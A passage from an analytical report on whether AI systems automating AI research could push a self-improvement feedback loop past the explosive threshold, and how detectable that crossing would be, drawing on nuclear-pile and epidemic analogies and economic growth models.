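Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and those programs have little in common with today's AI systems. The measurements of effort are also weak, since a count of researchers, for example, misses changes in their skill and the computers they use. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort probably overstates the return in chess by a lot. Cunningham and colleagues use that shortcut for AI. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of exactly one. Their tentative calibration for 2026 puts the whole loop below the threshold.

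Forethought reaches a higher figure. It raises the estimates in the table to account for gains they leave out, such as better prompting, fine-tuning and new abilities that don't show up as lower computing costs. It makes two upward adjustments, each of which could be as large as a factor of two, and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4 for the current return. It then halves this to 0.5 to 2, because computing power grew throughout the historical record but would not grow in a software-only explosion.

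These adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on judgement and are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and the threshold of one. The evidence supports a return near the threshold but doesn't establish which side it is on. GovAI leans further toward an explosion, concluding that diminishing returns would probably not prevent one, though it acknowledges that the data are limited and the models stylised.

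### Can better thinking replace more chips?

Forethought's downward adjustment points to the largest dispute about the software loop, which is whether the extra thinking from automation can substitute for more chips. If it can, AI researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking carefully. If thinking and chips are complements instead, millions of AI researchers will end up waiting for the same chips.

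Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the condition for acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input can replace another. When σ is above one, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. When σ is exactly one, λ counts only in proportion to the weight of thinking in research. With the *GATE* values, that weight would have to be more than 80% for growth to accelerate. When σ is below one, a fixed supply of chips caps effective research effort. Growth then accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

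One study estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can substitute for researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can replace some of the researchers' work.

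When Whitfill and Wu measured inputs in raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggested that the inputs were highly substitutable. But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to their size required more compute over time. When they counted these frontier-scale experiments instead, for the same laboratories and years, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

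The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, which controls for training compute but is meant to explain a quantity calculated from it. Its close statistical fit is therefore no reason to trust it. Whitfill and Wu also used total headcount rather than the number of researchers, and filled gaps in the pay data with figures from job advertisements. Neither estimate deserves much weight. The more useful result is that the answer changes completely with the definition of an experiment.

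Forethought gives several reasons why chips might matter less than they seem to. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same hardware. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

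Whitfill and Wu's second model contains an answer to the first of these points. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but they also make the best AI model on the same chips more capable. If useful experiments have to improve along with that AI model, the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu's model also implies that the ability to learn from small experiments would have to keep improving to remove the bottleneck.

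The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers must test ideas near the scale of the latest model, and whether AI can steadily reduce that need. GovAI calls the current evidence mixed for the same reason. A laboratory could learn a lot by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but acknowledge that it would be expensive.

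### The case that the loop never passes one

Sceptics have some direct evidence that the improvements AI finds soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns on that spending fell much more slowly. The agents' curve came from a single run on one task, so it can't establish a general limit, but it does show how a tool can find many improvements without being able to keep finding them.

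Another argument is that some algorithmic progress helps only at larger scales. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pretraining efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If developers stopped adding chips, some of the new algorithms might be of little use, and historical estimates would then overstate the return in a software-only explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing. An AI system working with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit them. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how well such a search would work.

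*Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a broader version of the sceptical case. Lambert accepts that AI is now central to AI development, but he expects much of the gain from each round of self-improvement to be lost to friction. He argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that most of the difficulty in finishing a model lies in the last few percent of performance.

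Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents would be much better than dozens. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that says the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can make the job more than ten times faster. In the Jones model, this would appear as a low λ that falls further as the workforce grows. Lambert adds that people will continue to decide which projects get billions of dollars of compute, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

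The argument about parallel work is the strongest of these, but it applies mainly to adding copies. Making each system think faster would speed up the sequential part too, and a better model may propose ideas that its predecessor would not. The limit on how many tasks a person can assign would also matter less if AI systems learned to plan the research, though Lambert doubts they will do this well enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Lambert's essay gives good reasons to expect a weaker loop, but it doesn't estimate the losses, so it can't show that they keep loop strength below one.

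He forecasts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. The implication for the threshold depends on the scale used to measure progress. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, scores rise by roughly the same number of points each time training compute doubles. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, steady exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency appears on that index as a straight line. That line could result from a weak loop with growing inputs, or from a loop strength of exactly one with no growth in inputs.

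## How a feedback loop amplifies progress below the threshold

A subcritical loop can't sustain growth by itself, but it multiplies outside inputs, which in AI research are the people and chips that companies keep adding. Physicists call this effect subcritical multiplication. It grows much stronger close to the threshold, and reactor builders and epidemiologists have used it to work out how close a reactor or a disease was to that point.

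### The sum behind the multiplication

Suppose a human researcher contributes one unit of improvement, and the loop strength is k. That unit leads to k further units, which lead to k² more, and so on. The total is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

Multiplying every term by k gives the same sum without its first term, so kS = S − 1. Rearranging gives

S = 1/(1 − k)

The sum is finite only if k is below one, because at one or above the terms never shrink. In the opening example, k was 0.9, so the 100 initial events led to ten times as many in all, or 1,000.

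| Loop strength k | Total from one unit, 1/(1 − k) | Rounds needed to reach 95% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 |

Raising k from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.75 to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, a step half as large, adds 15. The effect also takes longer to appear as k rises. At a k of 0.95, less than a quarter of the amplification appears in the first five rounds, and the rest comes from later descendants of the original unit.

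The same formula applies when outside units keep arriving. If one arrives every round, each round contains the newest arrival, k descendants of the one before it, k² descendants of the one before that, and so on. The number of units per round therefore rises and levels off at 1/(1 − k).

### Predicting when the pile would go critical

A few uranium atoms split without being hit by a neutron, so a pile has a small source of neutrons that doesn't depend on the chain reaction. While the pile is subcritical, a counter inside it gives a reading roughly proportional to that source multiplied by 1/(1 − k). The reading is hard to extrapolate because it climbs ever more steeply as k approaches one. Its inverse is much easier to extrapolate, since it is roughly proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at the threshold.

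Suppose a pile's counter records 200 neutrons a minute at layer 40, 250 at layer 44, 333 at layer 48 and 500 at layer 52. The counts are rising quickly, but it's hard to tell from them where the rise will lead. Their inverses are 0.005, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002, falling by 0.001 every four layers. The inverses will therefore reach zero at layer 60, and the builders know this eight layers in advance.

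Fermi's group plotted the inverse of the neutron count against the number of layers and extended the line to zero to estimate the critical size. According to Smyth, the measurements also guarded against reaching that size by accident. The word "Divergent" in the title of Fermi's report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), refers to what happens beyond the critical size, since a sum diverges when it has no finite value.

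The method worked because the group knew what was raising k and each layer raised it by a fairly predictable amount. Neutrons also multiply so quickly that the count could settle before the workers added the next layer. Neither condition is guaranteed in AI research.

### Measuring a reproduction number below one

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease keeps jumping from animals to people but doesn't spread well between people. Each jump starts a chain of infections that soon dies out. The average number of cases in a chain, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *R*), so epidemiologists can estimate *R* from the chain sizes. If the average is two, for example, *R* is 0.5.

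Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, applied this to mpox (then called monkeypox), a relative of smallpox. They used records from 1980 to 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, where investigators had visited outbreaks and judged who had caught the virus from an animal. Of the 209 cases, 147 had started a chain and the other 62 had caught the virus from another person. The average chain therefore had 1.42 cases, which gives an *R* of 0.30 (90% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.40). Full contact tracing, which needs far more work, gave the same estimate.

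The result depends on distinguishing people infected by animals from people infected by other people, because counting outside inputs as feedback makes a loop look stronger than it is. In 19 of the 125 outbreaks, more than one person had caught the virus from an animal. If the investigators had treated every outbreak as a single chain, the same 209 cases would have given an *R* of 0.40.

For the same reason, a rise in total cases is weak evidence by itself that a disease has begun to spread more easily between people. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith cite reports that mpox had become 20 times as common since the eradication of smallpox in the late 1970s. More infections from animals, easier spread between people, or both could have caused the increase. If spread between people explained all of it, the average chain would have grown from 1.4 cases to about 28, and *R* would have reached 0.96. That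 change would have been easy to see in the chain sizes, because no chain in the 1980s records had more than six cases.

A single large chain is less informative because it could occur without any change in *R*. Most people with mpox infected nobody, while a few infected several others. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith calculated that at the 1980s values, the largest of 100 chains had a 95% chance of staying below 17 cases. If they had assumed that patients varied less in how many people they infected, they would have put that limit at ten and raised more false alarms. In a more extreme example, *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* puts *R* at 0.67 for an outbreak in the Chinese city of Tianjin, where five of the 43 chains accounted for 78 of the 135 cases.

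The method also can't detect that a disease has crossed the threshold, because any finite average chain size gives an *R* below one, even if *R* is really above one and the chains seen so far happened to die out. It measures *R* well as *R* approaches one, but detecting the crossing requires other evidence.

Smallpox vaccination also protects against mpox, but most countries had stopped vaccinating by around 1980, so the share of people with no protection grew every year. This would have raised *R* gradually. From 2022, mpox spread from person to person in dozens of countries that had no infected animals to restart chains of transmission.

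Falling immunity was only one cause. The 2022 outbreak spread largely through sexual contact, especially in closely connected networks of men who have sex with men, and changes in the virus's genes suggested that it had already been passing between people for several years. *R* could therefore be above one in those networks and below one in the wider population. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith had concluded in 2013 that mpox could establish itself among people only after a significant demographic change or an adaptation of the virus. That was reasonable given their data, but chains in Congolese households in the 1980s couldn't show how the virus would behave in a very different network. An average loop strength for AI research could be similarly misleading if one kind of research or one laboratory had a much stronger loop than the rest.

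### The same multiplication in AI research

In AI research, the feedback loop multiplies the growth rate of efficiency rather than its level. The derivation below is original to this report but starts from a published equation.

Cunningham and colleagues show how the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g, changes over time in the Jones model. Growth in research effort raises g in proportion to λ, which is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. Growth in efficiency lowers g in proportion to β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

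Now let effort come from two places. Outside inputs, meaning people and chips, grow at a rate x. Effort also rises by s percent whenever efficiency rises by 1%, because more efficient AI does more of the research. Total effort then grows at x + sg, and substituting this into the published equation gives

dg/dt = g(λx − (β − λs)g)

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the rate at which growth settles. This rate is λx/β without feedback (s = 0) and λx/(β − λs) with it. If we write loop strength as k = (λ/β)s, feedback multiplies the settled rate by 1/(1 − k), the same factor as in the pile.

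For example, suppose outside inputs triple every year, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Without feedback, efficiency would grow by about 73% a year. A loop strength of 0.5 would double the growth rate, so efficiency would triple every year. At 0.8, it would rise almost sixteenfold every year. All three rates still depend on growing outside inputs.

Amplified growth can also distort estimates of the return to research, λ/β. In the example with a loop strength of 0.5, efficiency and outside inputs both triple each year, so an analyst who counted only people and chips would estimate the return at 1 instead of 0.5. This is the mpox error in reverse, because the analyst attributes to outside inputs growth that the feedback caused.

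### When the approach is visible and when it is quiet

When loop strength changes, growth takes time to settle at its new rate. Near that rate, the remaining gap shrinks by about 63% over a period of 1/(λx). This adjustment time is 1.8 years in the example. It would be about eleven months with a λ of 1, and 2.3 years with the *GATE* model's λ of 0.4.

Large changes in loop strength take longer to have their full effect because growth has further to rise. If loop strength jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 overnight, growth would eventually become ten times as fast, but getting halfway there would take about four years.

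Whether people see the threshold coming therefore depends on how the time over which the loop strengthens compares with the adjustment time. Suppose loop strength rises steadily from 0.5 to one, starting from settled growth in which efficiency triples each year. Solving the equation for different speeds of rise gives these results:

| Time for loop strength to rise from 0.5 to one | Growth rate at the threshold, compared with the start | Yearly gain in efficiency at that rate |
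|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.14 times | 3.5-fold |
| 2 years | 1.6 times | 6-fold |
| 5 years | 2.9 times | 25-fold |
| 10 years | 5.5 times | about 430-fold |

If the rise takes ten years, it will be obvious. Progress would be more than five times as fast by the time the loop reached the threshold, though the improvements might well run out before then. A two-year rise would also leave clear signs, at least for people with good data.

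In the six-month case, the threshold would arrive during a quiet period. Halfway through, loop strength would be 0.75, enough to double the growth rate eventually, but the rate would have risen by only 3%. By the threshold, the yearly gain would have risen from threefold to 3.5-fold. Existing measurements are too rough to detect that change. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of recent efficiency gains across all of model development, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

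The ratio in the middle column doesn't depend on the starting value of 0.5. For any steady rise in loop strength to one that begins with settled growth, the ratio is T/(1 − e^(−T)), where T is the time the rise takes divided by the adjustment time. The ratio does depend on how fast outside inputs grow. If a chip shortage halved their growth rate, growth would take twice as long to adjust, and a two-year rise in loop strength would give less warning. Slower investment would delay progress but could also make the approach to the threshold quieter.

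Researchers could in principle make an AI version of Fermi's plot by tracking the inverse of the growth rate. If the loop strengthened slowly, this inverse would fall toward zero as loop strength approached one. But the inverse lags behind loop strength by about the adjustment time, so in the six-month case it would still be at 87% of its starting value when the loop crossed the threshold. AI research also has no input that, like Fermi's layers, can be counted and raises loop strength by a known amount. Without one, the plot could show that the loop had been strengthening but not how much more it had to strengthen to reach the threshold.

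The calculation assumes that the loop can strengthen without any sudden increase in the amount of research being done. But a system good enough to strengthen the loop will often add a lot of research effort as soon as a laboratory adopts it. If λ is 0.5, a tool that quadrupled effective research effort would double the growth rate at once, before any feedback. A quiet period therefore requires a fast rise in loop strength and an AI contribution that either stays fairly small until late or grows steeply without a large jump in total effort. This makes a completely quiet approach less likely than the six-month row suggests.

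### Large speed-ups without a runaway

Full automation of AI research would probably cause such a jump, and the result could be dramatic even if loop strength stayed below one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a technical note on the Alignment Forum. According to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post summarising the note, a model with a return to research of 0.7 still gave 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no growth in compute.

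The Jones model can produce a similar figure. Suppose efficiency has been tripling each year, the return is 0.7 with a λ of 0.5, and automation immediately makes software progress five times as fast. If AI systems then do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the first year brings about 3.3 years' worth of software progress at the old pace, the second 1.8 and the third 1.3. Progress returns to its original speed after nearly three and a half years, by which time the total is almost seven years' worth.

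Most of the first year's gain comes from the initial fivefold jump, which would have produced about two years of progress without feedback. The loop adds the rest by producing better AI researchers, which partly offset the growing difficulty of the work.

Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, estimates a different quantity, the lasting speed-up when compute keeps growing. He credits Greenblatt with the point that automation would speed up progress even without an explosion, and he calculates two effects. First, the supply of researchers would grow with the supply of chips instead of with hiring, and extra training compute would make each AI researcher more productive. The second effect is subcritical multiplication by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the strength of the loop through AI's own research. Using inputs he describes as quick best guesses, Davidson estimates that software progress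 would become 3.3 times as fast. He assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress and that the half due to compute doesn't speed up, so overall progress would become about 2.1 times as fast.

The two results are compatible because Greenblatt's figure describes a burst that fades when the chip supply is fixed, while Davidson's describes a faster pace that continues as long as companies keep adding chips. Davidson's lower figure for overall progress is also a useful correction, since a year of software progress is not the same as a year of AI progress.

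Both depend on how much a large number of AI researchers could do with the chips available. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with as much compute as a present-day laboratory but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress than the laboratory should also expect a laboratory with a huge number of fast AI researchers to make much more.

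The comparison is helpful but inconclusive. Removing most of a laboratory's researchers could badly slow its work even if adding millions more would do little, because chips may already be the bottleneck. The disagreement over whether thinking can replace experiments therefore matters as much to the size of a subcritical speed-up as to the threshold.

Gradual automation would also make the jump smaller. If AI systems had already doubled the pace of research before they took over the last of the work, reaching five times the human-only pace would be only a 2.5-fold increase. People would have seen the earlier doubling, and researchers would already have used up some of the easy improvements.

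A large speed-up after automation would therefore not prove that the loop had crossed the threshold. In the example with a return of 0.7, progress slows from five times its old pace to 2.3 times within a year, whereas above the threshold it would keep getting faster. The two cases might look the same for the first few months, and in either one a government would have to deal with several years of software progress in one year.

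## Why growth just above the threshold looks like ordinary progress

A feedback loop can be above the threshold for some time before anyone can tell. Its strength may be only slightly above one, each cycle takes time, and the growth it produces is at first small compared with growth from other sources. Poor measurement delays detection further, as it did with COVID-19 in the United States in early 2020.

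### Undetected spread in Washington State

On 19 January 2020, a person who had returned from Wuhan four days earlier visited a clinic in Snohomish County, near Seattle, and became the first confirmed US case of COVID-19. Until 27 February, official guidance gave priority to testing people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known patient. The country reported 59 more cases in those weeks, none of them in Washington State. On 28 February, doctors in Snohomish County identified a patient who fitted neither description.

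Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, compared the genomes of 455 virus samples from the state. They traced 384 of these to a single introduction, with a common ancestor around 2 February. They estimated that infections in this group had doubled every 3.4 days. The virus had been spreading for three to six weeks before anyone noticed.

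At that rate, one infection on 2 February becomes about 50 by 21 February, 200 by 28 February and 2,300 by 11 March. The growth rate is the same throughout, but for most of February there were very few infections to detect. Bedford and colleagues also tested samples that the Seattle Flu Study had collected from people with respiratory illness. All 5,270 samples from before 21 February were negative, and 65 of the 5,112 from the next three and a half weeks were positive. They estimate that about one person in 2,000 was infected on 1 March.

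The source of the outbreak is less certain. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (Worobey and colleagues, 2020) concluded that public health workers had stopped the earliest West Coast introductions and that later arrivals started the outbreaks. But Bedford and colleagues dated the spread using viral genomes from the outbreak itself, so their estimate doesn't depend on whether the January patient started the outbreak.

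*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) put the virus's *R*₀ between 2.4 and 2.8, well above the epidemic threshold of 1. Its early spread still went undetected because there were few cases and testing was narrow. A virus with an *R* of 1.1 would have been much harder to spot.

### Imports, noise and late reports

Imported cases made the spread look subcritical. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (Schuchat, 2020) reports 14 cases diagnosed in the US by 23 February, excluding people the government had flown home. Twelve were travellers from China and two were members of patients' households. The chain-size method that worked for mpox would have given an *R* of 0.14. That figure was bound to be low, because the testing rules targeted travellers and their contacts.

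Surveillance of respiratory illness didn't help, because seasonal flu was so common that a few more sick people made no visible difference. Reported cases then exaggerated the growth. Davis and colleagues estimate that US testing had found 9 in every 1,000 infections by 8 March and 17 in every 1,000 by 14 March, so the count would have nearly doubled in six days even without new infections. Schuchat reports that known cases rose more than 1,000-fold in three weeks, whereas doubling every 3.4 days would produce only a 72-fold rise. Wider testing and outbreaks elsewhere probably account for much of the difference.

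Chance can also hide an *R* above one. In a simple model of transmission, a single imported case starts a lasting outbreak with probability 1 − 1/*R*, which is 9% at an *R* of 1.1 and 33% at 1.5. *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* (Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues, 2016) studies how long a population can be above the threshold before its first major outbreak. The wait is longer when infections arrive rarely or *R* rises slowly. If falling vaccination caused the outbreak, restoring coverage to its level just before the outbreak may not bring *R* back below one, because *R* may have passed one well before then.

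In simulations by Parag and Donnelly (2022), reported in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, analysts who saw every case still couldn't reliably detect a rise in *R* above one until roughly one generation time later. When *R* fell below one, they detected the change five to ten times faster, because cases are usually numerous when control measures begin and scarce when a disease starts to return.

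Averages can hide the rise too, as the mpox case suggested and *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* demonstrates. If a group with an *R* of 1.5 has a tenth of the infections and everyone else has an *R* of 0.9, the average is 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1.

Most of these problems have counterparts in AI research. Improvements that come from people and chips resemble imported cases, benchmark scores are noisy, and outsiders may learn of a system months after its developer starts using it. Chance extinction matters less because AI researchers constantly find new improvements.

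### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the time taken by each trip round the loop into a model of AI research. He measures research capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. The model has four main quantities:

- Recursive gain, *a*, is the percentage rise in research productivity from 1% more capability, if all of the benefit reaches later systems.
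- Operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment.
- Frontier hardening, σ (sigma), is the percentage fall in research productivity as 1% more capability uses up the easier ideas. It has no connection with the elasticity of substitution, for which economists use the same letter.
- The delay, τ (tau), is the time between an improvement and its effect on later research.

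The speed of improvement is

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here x is capability and r is the baseline contribution of people and compute. The factor f(x) falls as the frontier hardens, and e^Φ is the boost from AI, which depends on capability as it was τ years earlier. Burtsev's reproduction number compares the boost with the hardening:

R = χa/σ

If *a* is 2, χ is 0.6 and σ is 1, then 1% more capability has two opposing effects on research productivity, eventually raising it by 1.2% and lowering it by 1%. R is therefore 1.2, and the loop is supercritical. R is the same quantity as loop strength in the Jones model, with β in place of σ. It doesn't depend on the baseline r, so in this model more staff and chips speed up progress without moving the loop across the threshold. They could still move it across indirectly, for example by letting a laboratory test more of its AI systems' ideas.

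### How slowly a small lead grows

Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its usual trend. The lead shrinks if R is below one and grows if R is above one. Its growth rate, written here as z, satisfies

z + vσ = vσR × e^(−zτ)

where v is the speed of the underlying trend. The last factor is there because today's boost comes from the lead as it was τ years ago, when it was smaller. Close to the threshold, this simplifies to

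z ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

An R only slightly above one makes the top of the fraction small, and a longer delay makes the bottom larger. If vσ is 1 per year and σ is also 1, efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, close to the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume. The full equation then gives these doubling times for a small lead:

| R | No delay | Half-year delay | Half-year delay, unlimited research speed |
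|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.9 years | 10.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 9 months | 4 months |

A lead of one week would take 32 years to grow to eight weeks at an R of 1.1, seven years at 1.5 and just over two years at 3. Growth at 1.1 is slow mostly because R is close to the threshold. The delay matters more at 3, where it roughly doubles the time.

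The last column shows a limit that Burtsev derives. z can't exceed ln R/τ, however fast the research is, because each trip round the loop multiplies the lead by at most R. Past a certain point, only a shorter loop makes the lead grow faster. At an R of 1.5, cutting the delay from six months to one would lower the minimum doubling time from ten months to less than two.

If outside inputs are fixed, the growth rate of efficiency follows the same pattern. At an R of 1.1, that rate rises by about 7% in the first year. Few people would notice the resulting change from a 2.7-fold yearly gain to a 2.9-fold one.

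### Growth from people and chips

In practice, outside inputs grow, and this can hide the threshold. In the earlier example with a loop strength of 0.5, people, chips and efficiency all tripled every year. Suppose loop strength jumps overnight to 0.9 at one laboratory and 1.1 at another. At that moment, the growth of outside inputs raises each laboratory's growth rate by 55% a year. The combined effect of the loop and rising difficulty subtracts 11 percentage points from that rate of increase at the first laboratory and adds 11 at the second.

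If the feedback has no delay, efficiency rises 3.9-fold in the following year at the subcritical laboratory and 4.9-fold at the supercritical one. An outsider would struggle to tell the two apart, because published estimates of recent gains differ by much more than this. In the second year the difference is obvious, with gains of 7.4-fold and 34-fold.

Growing inputs make the crossing harder to see at first, but they also shorten the quiet period. The supercritical laboratory's growth rate doubles within a year. With fixed inputs, a half-year delay and the same loop strength, the same doubling would take nearly nine years. A long quiet period above the threshold is therefore most plausible if investment has stalled.

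### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev runs his model with four values of recursive gain and a half-year delay. Capability starts at 0 in 2026 and can't pass 1, the limit of the current research approach. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Operational closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1, while the frontier hardens at an increasing rate. The values of R below come from his formula.

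| Scenario | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the smooth-scaling scenario, the loop never comes close to the threshold, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the weak scenario, R is above one only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, so the supercritical period ends well before AGI. There is no obvious takeoff when R crosses one, though AGI still arrives 11 years early.

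The loop crosses the threshold from below only in the weak scenario. The two faster scenarios start above it, but the rapid scenario still takes four and a half years to reach AGI, and then less than six months to reach superintelligence. Although its R is 3.75, its baseline progress is so slow that a small lead at first doubles only about every three and a half years.

The scenarios show that a quiet crossing is possible, but they are not forecasts and don't show how likely it is. Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and picked the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour. He says no direct evidence yet determines the recursive gain, the hardening or the rise in closure.

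He also models research groups that learn from one another. In his "open ecosystem", three groups each have an R below one, but they share so many improvements that the network is supercritical. In this scenario, superintelligence follows AGI after 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years when laboratories keep most improvements to themselves. An auditor who measured only each group's internal loop would find all three below the threshold and miss that the network is above it.

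### Why the generation time matters

In the delay-free example with a loop strength of 1.1, the growth rate becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating feedback as continuous. Real loops work in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite.

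Suppose the gain from each step equals the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each step lasts half a year, these five steps take two and a half years. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability reaches infinity by the end of the first step.

Ord proves that growth can approach a vertical line only if capability has no upper limit and generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continuing in that pattern, would all fit into two years, so adding the same amount of capability in each one would be enough to produce a vertical line. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continuing in that pattern, also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so no rate of improvement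 per generation could produce a vertical line.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a process of the first kind, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall that far, since every kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the loop could not get any shorter, and finally level off. Burtsev's limit, ln R/τ, reflects the same constraint. Neither result is very reassuring, since 3.3 million-fold growth in two and a half years would be overwhelming even though it is finite.

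### When different curves become conspicuous

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, while in doubly exponential growth the rate itself grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. The table compares curves that start with the same growth rate. The doubly exponential and hyperbolic curves both reach ten times that rate after nine years.

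| Growth rate compared with the start | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Never | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 times | Never | 2.7 years | 5 years |
| 5 times | Never | 6.3 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | Never | 9 years | 9 years |

Acceleration becomes noticeable later on the hyperbolic curve than on the doubly exponential one, and leaves less time afterwards. Once the growth rate has doubled, it takes just over six years to reach ten times its starting value on the doubly exponential curve, and four years on the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic curve becomes vertical a year after that. The Jones model gives this hyperbolic curve if efficiency initially triples each year, the loop strength is about 1.09, β is 1, inputs are fixed and there is no delay. A real loop with a minimum generation time would eventually fall below it.

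People notice exponential growth only when the total becomes large, as happened with infections in Washington. The scale of measurement also matters, because an index like Epoch AI's shows exponential growth as a straight line and would show doubly exponential growth as an ordinary exponential curve.

Early data may not be enough to tell the accelerating curves apart. In Ord's example, growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months might suggest a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite.

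### How long a yearly measure would take

Suppose an institute publishes a yearly estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grew. The estimate's random error has a standard deviation equal to 20% of the normal growth rate, so a true gain of 2.7-fold usually appears as something between 2.2-fold and 3.3-fold. The institute raises an alarm when an estimate is more than two standard deviations above normal, or above about 4.1-fold. Chance would cause a false alarm about once in 44 years.

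If loop strength jumps from exactly one to 1.1, with fixed outside inputs, a half-year delay and growth governed by Burtsev's equation, the true yearly gains are about 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.6 and 4.0-fold. The institute has a 46% chance of raising an alarm within four years and a 72% chance within five. Combining the estimates doesn't help much, because their expected total does not reach two standard deviations above normal until the fifth year.

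If loop strength jumps to 1.5 instead, the gains are 3.4-fold and 5.9-fold, and the institute has a 97% chance of raising an alarm by the second estimate. At a loop strength of 3, the first estimate shows a gain of about tenfold and is almost certain to trigger the alarm.

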